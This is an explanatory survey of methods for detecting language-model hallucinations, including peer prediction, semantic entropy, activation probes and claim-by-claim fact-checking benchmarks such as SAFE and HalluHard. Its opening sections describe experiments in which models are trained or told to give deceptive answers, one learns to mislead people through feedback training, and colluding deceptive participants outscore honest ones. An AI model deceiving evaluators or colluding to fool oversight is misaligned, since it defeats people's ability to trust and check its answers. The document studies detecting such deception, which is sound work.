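Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from existing test sets, using the correct answers only to check the results. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) They then trained the model to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using a model with only 0.135 billion parameters as the expert. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

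In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to deceive and others to be honest, then checked how well the scores separated the two groups. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally worked better as this gap grew, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers suggest that a capable expert can work out the answer alone, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one harms it a lot. The researchers found the same trend with a model that had learned, through ordinary training on human feedback, to mislead people.

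The advantage of weak experts was less consistent when the researchers tested individual pairings. A 3-billion-parameter expert gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model the higher score on only 44% of questions, below the 50% expected by chance. A 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 81% of questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter participant, even though the expert was the stronger model. The correlation between scores and correct answers fell as the expert grew, from 0.19 with 0.5 billion parameters to −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.24. The researchers point out that correlations with right-or-wrong labels tend to be low, but this doesn't explain why two of them are negative.

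How well the method works also depends on the subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy, both averaged by subject area, was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method therefore seems least suited to facts like the botanist's birthplace, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

### Comparing answers with imperfect references

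FEWL, the early hallucination score by Wei and colleagues, compares a tested answer with answers from several reference models and weights each reference answer by an estimate of that model's expertise on the question. To estimate expertise, FEWL has a language model write wrong answers to the question and then correct them. For example, one wrong answer is that watermelon seeds are poisonous, and the corrected version is that they are not. A reference model's expertise score is its answer's similarity to the closest corrected answer minus its similarity to the closest wrong one.

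Suppose these similarities are 0.7 and 0.2 for one reference model and 0.4 and 0.6 for another. Their expertise scores are 0.5 and −0.2, which FEWL converts into weights of e^0.5/(e^0.5 + e^−0.2) = 67% and 33%. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, one reference has at most about 7.4 times the weight of another, so even a very poor one keeps some influence.

FEWL also subtracts a "laziness penalty" if the tested answer resembles the reference models' answers to similar questions. For example, a model that names red, green and blue as the primary colours both in painting and on screens has probably failed to distinguish the two cases. The answer "studied at a leading university and travelled widely" is also too generic, since it might fit hundreds of botanists.

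On 940 questions with GPT-4 as the reference, FEWL scored a correct answer above a hallucinated one 73.2% of the time, against 69.9% for FEWL with equal weights and 65.9% when the answers were compared with a single GPT-4 answer. To save time, Wei and colleagues used several answers from one model as the references, so the test does not show how well FEWL weights different models. Their theoretical guarantee also assumes that the tested and reference answers are independent given the best possible answer. Models that have learned the same falsehood would violate this assumption. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that at least one reference model must have learned something relevant to the question. A model that has learned nothing about the botanist might list her real birthplace among the deliberately wrong answers.

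*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) evaluates models on reviewing research papers, a task with no single right answer. It uses human reviews as references, but they don't have to be correct. Its metric, GEM, calculates the same difference in log probability as peer prediction and averages it over many papers. The average estimates the mutual information between a model's reviews and the human ones, which is how much one review reduces uncertainty about the other.

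Two reviews can also predict each other just because they share a style or topic. GEM therefore first has a language model rewrite both in a uniform style. A variant, GEM-S, gives the model the paper's abstract before it estimates either probability, so repeating the abstract adds little to a review's score.

GEM-S scores agreed with human grades slightly less than a GPT-4o judge's scores did, but they were harder to inflate. On about 180 student reviews graded by an instructor, the rank correlation with the grades was 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for the judge. The researchers then replaced human reviews of 300 conference papers with fake ones that a model had written from the abstracts alone. This raised the judge's scores by 0.72 standard deviations and lowered GEM-S scores by 0.57. Adding meaningless sentences raised the judge's scores by 0.11 and slightly lowered GEM-S scores. The judge was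 more sensitive than GEM-S to the deletion of every other sentence, which lowered its scores by 1.29 and GEM-S scores by 0.41.

Several language models scored higher than human reviewers on GEM. When the metric also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers came first, so the ranking depends on what the evaluator treats as already known. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, GEM might rank GPT-4o highest.

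### Repeated runs of one model

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) replaces the other models with repeated runs of the same one. The aim is to measure how much information an answer carries about its task. Simply comparing two runs would underestimate this. Suppose each task is a fair coin toss, and the model reports the wrong side 10% of the time at random. The uncertainty about a fair coin is ln 2 = 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). After one report, 0.325 nats remain, so the report carries 0.368 nats about the coin. Two runs disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. Seeing one run leaves 0.471 nats of uncertainty about the other, so the two runs share only 0.222 nats.

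Robertson's method recovers the full 0.37 by counting how long it takes to get a matching answer. An evaluator keeps one answer and repeats the same task until the model gives a match on run a. The evaluator also runs the model on randomly chosen tasks until it gives a match on run b. The score is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(b − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(a − 1))

where a sum is 0 if its run number is 1. If the first repeat matches, and so does the third random task, the score is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Single scores vary widely, but their average equals the information that the answer carries about the task. A hallucination detector that only checks whether repeated samples agree would approve of a model that always answers "London". Here, that model would score 0, because its answers to other questions match just as quickly.

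The coin example takes five runs on average, but longer answers need many more. Two biographies almost never match word for word, so the method uses a rule, called the critic, to group answers that count as the same, such as those naming the same birthplace. With 1,000 possible birthplaces, one score could take up to 2,001 runs on average. The runs must also be independent, and the model's behaviour must not change during the process. Robertson proves these results mathematically but does not test them on a language model.

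### Information without truth

The main objection to all these methods is that an answer can carry information without being true. If the model in the coin example reported the wrong side 90% of the time, its answers would still carry 0.37 nats of information, because anyone who knew about the inversion could recover the right side. Robertson notes that relabelling every answer loses no information. The determinant payment has the same weakness. If one of the two checkers inverts all its labels, each determinant changes from 25 to −25, but their product is still 625.

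One reply is to decide in advance what counts as agreement. In Robertson's example, two models both know which side a coin landed on, but one starts reporting the opposite. Under a rule that always rewards equal answers, their score falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If the evaluator instead adjusts the rule to fit the reports, opposite answers come to count as matches and the score stays at 1.25. Even a fixed rule would fail if both models inverted their answers, or if the second model were another run of the first.

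In Qiu and colleagues' method, ordinary language offers some protection. If the source denies that the botanist went to Java, the expert will probably assign a lower probability to a target answer that says she did. But this works only while enough of the other participants are honest. When two or three of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored them higher than the honest ones. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues say that protecting the method against collusion needs more work. An evaluator can detect a complete inversion with only five labelled answers, which are enough to tell, with about 99% reliability, whether a model is right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

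A false belief that many models share is much harder to detect. Lu and colleagues cite the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. One solution is to ask people to predict the others' answers too, and choose the answer that is more popular than they predicted. Suppose 65% say yes, but the average prediction is 75%. "No" has 35% of the votes instead of the expected 25%, so the method chooses it. This works because people who know the capital also expect others to get it wrong. The method needs some respondents who know the right answer, and a group of models trained on the same mistake may not include any.

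Qiu and colleagues make a similar argument for peer prediction. A participant that knows the right answer can often predict others' mistakes, but one that doesn't know it can't predict a well-informed answer. This asymmetry helps a correct source only if the expert can infer the common mistake from the correct answer. If a source answers only "Harrisburg" and the expert's probability that the target will say "Philadelphia" drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the source loses 0.92 even though it is correct.

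Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing experts by testing them on a small set of tasks with known answers. An evaluator would have to choose tasks close to the intended use, because an expert that works well in mathematics may still reward false answers about an obscure botanist.

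## Detecting hallucination from the model's own uncertainty

Peer prediction needs several models, but an evaluator with only one can ask it the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. The model will probably name the same birthplace for the botanist every time if its training text covered the botanist's life well, but it may answer Leiden, then Ghent, then Utrecht if not. Some detectors compare the repeated answers directly, some calculate the entropy of their meanings, and some look for signs of error in the model's internal activity. None of them checks an answer against the outside world, so they are worst at catching falsehoods that a model repeats every time.

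### Comparing repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the premise with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model gives "footballer" a much higher probability than "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the model is likely to pick a wrong one. The detectors that need the least compute read these probabilities from a single answer. They look for improbable words or for high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many possible next words.

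But word probabilities can be misleading. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) points out that entropy can be high because the model's probability is split between different answers, or only between spellings of the same answer, such as "St" and "Saint". Some companies also don't reveal the probabilities. SelfCheckGPT avoids both problems by comparing whole answers.

The model first writes a main answer at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the most probable words. It then writes 20 more answers at temperature 1, which lets chance affect the choice of words, and a program compares each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether the sampled answer supports the sentence, counting "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. If 14 of the 20 samples support the sentence about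 Leiden, its average score is 6/20, or 0.3.

A version that needs less computation uses the samples to estimate the probability of each word in the main answer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a form in which a geometric mean word probability of 0.3 gives a hallucination score of 0.7.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages about people that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers report the area under the precision–recall curve instead of AUROC. This area is roughly the average share of flags that are right across different cut-offs. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, compared with 87.5 for the best method using GPT-3's own word probabilities and 73.0 for random flagging. Finding wholly invented sentences in passages that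 were not wholly invented was much harder, and SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random flagging.

The method needs no labels for training, but it needs 20 extra answers for each passage. Comparing each sentence in an eight-sentence passage with every extra answer takes 160 comparisons. Using four extra answers instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human scores for whole passages only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

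### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

The method samples ten answers and puts answers with the same meaning in one cluster. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same. A language model or a smaller entailment model makes this decision. The semantic entropy is

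SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c. The standard version calculates p(c) from the probabilities of the sampled answers. If these are unavailable, the evaluator can use the share of answers in each cluster, which works about as well.

Suppose six of the ten answers name Leiden, three Ghent and one Utrecht. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90. Ten different birthplaces would give 2.30. If all ten answers name Leiden, the entropy is 0, even if the botanist was born elsewhere.

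The program compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of every existing cluster. Ten answers therefore take 18 checks if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. The clustering can also go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

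Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and simple maths problems, with 400 questions from each of five datasets. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without clustering. The method used no training labels, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

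Later tests on newer models gave similar AUROCs but raised doubts about whether sampling more answers is worth the extra computation. *The Illusion of Progress* found average AUROCs of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Mistral 7B on three question sets, using labels from a model judge. Simple answer-length statistics did about as well. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), semantic entropy with 16 samples did not consistently beat entropy from word probabilities.

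Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found the same on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy reached 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B, while word entropy reached 0.94 and 0.84 without extra samples. This may be because they measured word entropy only on the words that named the answer, which removes much of the variation in phrasing that clustering is meant to handle.

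### Dividing a long answer into units

Clustering whole biographies by meaning would put almost every one in its own cluster, so the entropy would always be near its maximum. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues found that even when the model had the facts right, one new sentence might describe the person's family and another their profession.

One method splits a biography into claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times. A program calculates the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the questions for that claim. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But a biography with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need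 120 short answers.

With only four answers per question, the entropy can take five values: 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 and 1.39. These values are also hard to compare between claims. If the answers give the botanist's birth year as 1823, 1824, 1825 and 1826, the entropy is 1.39. If two answers say she worked in Java and two say Brazil, the entropy is only 0.69, although this disagreement is more serious. A vague claim, such as that she studied plants, will have an entropy of 0. The question "In which year did she visit Java?" presupposes the visit, so consistent answers would not show that she went.

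SelfCheckGPT has a different problem with long answers. A sampled biography may leave out a true fact. If only 3 of 20 samples mention the botanist's brother, a true sentence about him could score 0.85, because samples that omit him count as not supporting the sentence. A sentence can also contain both true and false claims. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) therefore compares the samples fact by fact.

Obeso and colleagues score individual names, dates, places and citations instead. These are easy to locate in a text, and a program can score them as the model writes. But a sentence can be false even if every name in it is real. For example, "She won the Linnean Medal" can refer to a real person and a real prize even if she never won it.

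### Training a probe on the model's activations

As a model processes each word, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the text is false. The simplest version multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w contains the weights, b is the constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

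Such a probe needs labelled examples to learn its weights. Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers containing many facts, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the names, dates and other details. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. The labelling system found 80.6% of 904 errors that the researchers had planted in Wikipedia passages, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers, including some short ones.

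The AUROC results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Method | LongFact (long answers) | HealthBench (long medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The LoRA probe also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, which can slightly change what the model writes. Both probes need no extra samples and add almost no computation, but the evaluator must have access to the activations. Neither probe was trained on HealthBench answers. However, the same system labelled the long answers for training and testing, so part of the probes' lead may come from learning patterns in how that system labels.

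The results are still too weak for many uses. At a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of true details, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the false ones on LongFact. Suppose 100 biographies contain 1,500 true details and 500 false ones. The probe would catch 360 of the false details, miss 140, and wrongly flag 150 true ones. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to stop a model's answer when the score became too high. They report that when this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

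Training probes only on short answers takes fewer resources, but their AUROC on long answers stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in a classifier trained on activations, which performed worse when the questions came from a different dataset.

A probe may also be detecting something other than the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues had one model read text that another had written, and applied a probe to the reader's activations. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe scored text written by its own model. The reader's activations can't contain the writer's uncertainty, so the probe must rely on features of the text or on what the reader has learned about the subject.

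Some probes can be trained without answers labeled true or false. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) names two such methods, CCS and HaloScope. Another option is to train a probe to predict semantic entropy. Once trained, the probe avoids repeated sampling, but semantic entropy, its training target, is still low when the model consistently gives the same false answer.

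### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that semantic entropy doesn't address consistent errors, such as common misconceptions learned from training data. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly such errors affect different detectors. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the wrong main answer. They then tested the detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied, using four models and two sets of short questions. The AUROCs ranged as follows:

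| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than chance on self-consistent errors. These errors have an entropy near 0, while some correct answers vary a little, so the method ranks the errors as safer than those answers. This result follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors. The probes' drop in performance is more informative, because the selection didn't use activations. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the same-dataset range to 0.81–0.93. This is probably because the second model often doesn't make the same error as the first, although models share more errors than chance would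 predict.

Self-consistent errors also become a larger share of all errors as models grow. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

It matters whether an error persists across different prompts as well as across repeated samples. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident hallucinations recur across different settings. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separated errors that persist across prompts from errors that appear with only some prompts. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, persisted. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, a much larger share of errors seemed to be guesses.

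The same study tested whether four detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, tracked correctness or only consistency on TruthfulQA. All four had a statistically significant relation with consistency, but none did with correctness. SelfCheckGPT and entropy narrowly missed significance for correctness (both p-values were about 0.065), so a weak relation remains possible.

A model may repeat a falsehood even though it can give the right answer in other circumstances. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) first identified questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the prompt without changing the question's meaning. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting wrong answers had high certainty, depending on the model and the test. These figures don't cover all hallucinations, because the study left out questions the model couldn't answer when asked directly.

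Drawing more samples could help detect other errors. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* studied nine models and found that in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 20% at the decisive word. The share rose with model size. If each new sample had a 20% chance of giving the right answer, ten samples would all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Sampling would therefore usually reveal a disagreement, but not which answer was right.

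### Asking the model how confident it is

An evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. These statements are also generated text, so somebody has to compare them with the truth. A model is calibrated if about 95 of every 100 answers it labels "95% sure" are correct. Simhi and colleagues cite studies that found self-reported certainty often unreliable. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which probes outperformed confidence stated in words.

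A method called P(True) shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true" instead of asking it for a number. Farquhar and colleagues also put several sampled answers and up to 20 labelled examples in the prompt. Their version's average AUROC was 0.698, below semantic entropy's 0.790, but it seemed to improve with model size.

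In experiments by Tan and colleagues, P(True), used without extra samples or labelled examples, scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, higher than semantic entropy in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations. A model can therefore sometimes reject an answer it would otherwise keep repeating, though it often fails to.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) suggests combining entropy with a probe trained to predict correctness, because each can catch errors that the other misses. The probe needs labelled answers, and the experiments covered only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper warns that larger frontier models may fail differently.

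### What post-training does to confidence

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, a stage called post-training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used about 22,000 factual questions to compare five models before and after post-training. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's word probabilities.

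Calibration was measured by sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across these groups, weighted by group size. Suppose 600 answers have a confidence of 90% but an accuracy of 60%, and 400 have a confidence of 50% and an accuracy of 45%. The error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. For Mistral Nemo 12B, the error rose from 0.017 before post-training to 0.264 afterwards. Some of this increase came from a fall of 10 percentage points in accuracy, and the rest came from higher confidence.

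After post-training, the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose 10- to 35-fold across the five models. The error rate for a user who accepts only answers with that much confidence rose less, from 3–4% to 11–26%, because the number of confident correct answers also increased.

Chat formatting explains only part of the change. When Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the same plain prompts as the original models, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the originals did. The exact figures are uncertain, because the increase for Qwen3 8B with chat formatting was 35-fold in the main comparison but 10-fold in this test.

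More sampling didn't expose most of the confident errors. When the researchers sampled ten new answers to each question, the tuned models repeated the same invented answer in 68.4% of cases. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for the original models to 0.51 for the tuned ones. Tuned models in general are unlikely to show that drop. *The Illusion of Progress* found AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.76 for two tuned models, and Obeso and colleagues found even higher values on TriviaQA.

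Huang and colleagues also looked at which word each layer of a model would predict if it were the last. Confident false answers and confident correct answers emerged in much the same way, mostly in the final layers, and the researchers found no early sign that an answer would be wrong. Probes could still detect such errors, because they can use information in the activations that doesn't affect the predicted word. The probes that Tan and colleagues trained detected many self-consistent errors.

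All these detectors need a cut-off to accept or reject answers, and Alansari and Luqman warn that uncertainty-based methods are highly sensitive to this choice. An evaluator can rank answers without labels but needs labels to measure how many errors a cut-off lets through. A cut-off chosen before post-training may let through more errors afterwards. For Mistral 7B, the share of wrong answers above the 95% cut-off rose from 4% to 25%. An evaluator could estimate the new error rate to within about 6 percentage points by labelling a random sample of 200 answers above the cut-off.

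## Checking claims against outside evidence

A model that gives the same invented birthplace in every sample can pass tests of its uncertainty. A birth record or a reliable web page can expose the error, so many evaluators compare each claim in a text with outside evidence. Programs now do most of this checking, and most published hallucination rates for long answers come from some form of it.

### One paragraph through the pipeline

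Suppose a model writes this about the botanist:

"She was born in Leiden in 1823 and became one of the finest botanists of her century. In 1851 she went to Java, where she collected 300 orchids. She described twelve new species. She later taught in Utrecht, and she died in 1897. She would surely have opposed today's palm-oil plantations."

A language model splits the paragraph into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense alone. "In 1851 she went to Java" becomes two claims, one about the place and one about the year. The model also replaces "she" with the botanist's name so that a search engine can find the right person.

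The program then drops claims that evidence can't settle. "One of the finest" is an opinion, and nobody can check what she would have thought of palm oil. Professional fact-checkers make a similar selection. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has used a program since May 2025 to rank the day's claims. According to the newsletter News Machines, the ranking depends on how many people a claim affects, how specific it is, and whether it is a personal experience or a prediction, which nobody can check.

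For each remaining claim, the program searches for evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it:

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Leiden | Obituary agrees | Supported |
| Born in 1823 | Parish register gives 1832 | Contradicted |
| Went to Java | Her letters from Java | Supported |
| Went there in 1851 | Ship's passenger list | Supported |
| Collected 300 orchids there | Nothing | No evidence |
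| Described twelve new species | Plant-name index lists twelve | Supported |
| Taught in Utrecht | University yearbook | Supported |
| Died in 1897 | Obituary agrees | Supported |

The evidence supports six of the eight claims, so the paragraph scores 75%. Most scores count "contradicted" and "no evidence" alike as failures. But the claim that she collected 300 orchids only lacks evidence, and if it is true, the model's accuracy is seven out of eight, or 87.5%. Evaluators who report the two verdicts separately let readers see that the accuracy could be either 75% or 87.5%.

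### From FActScore to a score that counts omissions

Min, Krishna and colleagues made this procedure popular in 2023 with FActScore. Their score for one answer is

precision = S / (S + N)

where S is the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. A model's FActScore is the average over all the prompts it answers, and prompts it declines don't count. They tested models on biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence, and human annotators found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims.

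*Long-form factuality in large language models*, a 2024 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a search query for a claim, reads the short snippets returned, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE agreed with FActScore's human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When SAFE's developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. Part of that advantage may come from the evidence, since SAFE could search the whole web while the annotators had relied on Wikipedia.

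Precision has an obvious weakness. A model asked for a full biography could reply, "She was a botanist from Leiden." Both claims are true, so this reply scores 100% and beats the paragraph above, though it omits nearly everything the user wanted. SAFE's developers therefore added a measure of recall, based on the number K of supported facts that a reader would want:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

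If S is 0, the score is 0. With K set to 12, three possible answers about the botanist would score as follows:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 2 of 2 | 100% | 17% | 0.29 |
| The paragraph | 6 of 8 | 75% | 50% | 0.60 |
| A full page | 15 of 20 | 75% | 100% | 0.86 |

The choice of K can reverse this ranking. If the reader wants only two facts (K = 2), the single sentence scores 1 and both longer answers score 0.86. The SAFE paper reports results for K = 64, the median number of facts in the answers tested, and for K = 178, the maximum. The recall term also counts any supported fact about the subject, so an answer with twelve true statements about the botanist's garden would get full recall even if it left out her expeditions.

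### Following the citations in HalluHard

By 2025, the leading models rarely hallucinated on the questions written for SAFE. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on them can fall to around 1% even without web search. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until each conversation has three turns.

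Fan and colleagues define hallucination as output that neither the model's training data nor the documents in its prompt support. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, however. *HalluLens*, by Bang, Ji and colleagues, deals with this by building tasks from Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that most models have learned from them. *HalluHard* requires the model to cite a source for every factual claim, which tells the judge where to look, and treats a verifiable citation as evidence that the model is drawing on a real document.

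The judge, which uses GPT-5-mini, first checks that the cited source exists and matches the citation, and then that it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check. For example, one answer cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim failed the second check.

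Unlike SAFE, this judge opens whole web pages and PDFs. It searches for up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence, and bases its verdict on the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so for those the judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages or functions that don't exist.

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked five random claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. The hallucination rates for two leading models, in percent, were:

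| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but most of the improvement was on questions about research papers and medical guidelines. Its programming answers got slightly worse. The average also mixes two units, because the programming rate is the share of answers with at least one error, while hallucinations in the other fields are counted per claim.

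For research questions, Fan and colleagues report that search cut Claude's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The content figures include every claim with a failed reference, because the judge can't confirm what a missing source contains. Among claims with a sound reference, then, the share with unsupported content fell from about 74% to 24% for Claude, but only from about 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2 thinking. Search easily finds a paper's title, but the details are often in a PDF, and Fan and colleagues say the models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links they found.

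In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Models process the whole conversation each time they answer, and they sometimes repeat earlier mistakes. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. In programming, the rate fell as users moved from broad requests to fixing particular functions.

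More reasoning did not reliably lower hallucination rates. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude's rate stayed at about 45% at every level. Models that reasoned more also cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

Fan and colleagues argue that checking a fixed number of claims per answer keeps the comparison fair to models that write more. But this method doesn't measure omissions, so a model that made five safe claims per answer could still outscore one that made forty useful ones.

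### How well the HalluHard judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. Fan and colleagues compared three automatic judges with the verdicts on which the students agreed:

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
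| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

On content, HalluHard's judge was right on about seven more claims than SAFE and about four more than the OpenAI model. The comparison covered only ten answers, so it is weak evidence for ranking the judges. In another test, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts in the legal domain and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. The reviewer was asked whether the judge was right, which may have made agreement more likely.

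Errors at this rate wouldn't overturn the main result. If the judge is right on 87.9% of both supported and unsupported claims, the usual correction for its errors raises Claude's hallucination rate on research questions from 84.0% to about 95% without search, and lowers it from 29.6% to about 23% with search. Search would then help more than reported. But if the judge is too strict more often than it is too lenient, both reported rates are too high.

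### What can go wrong at each step

How a program splits a text affects the score. If it had kept "born in Leiden in 1823" and "went to Java in 1851" as single claims, the botanist's paragraph would have four supported claims out of six, or 67% instead of 75%. Splitting too finely can also hide errors in how facts are combined. If two botanists shared a name, and the model combined the birthplace of one with the career of the other, a search could find support for each separate claim even though the person described never existed.

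HalluHard's claims often contain several details, and the judge rejects a claim if any of them lacks support. If a claim has five details and each independently has an 80% chance of support, the claim fails 67% of the time. This strictness probably explains some of the high hallucination rates. For example, one answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice to guide struggling students with questions, and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge rejected it because the sample questions weren't in the book, but the students reviewing the claim accepted it.

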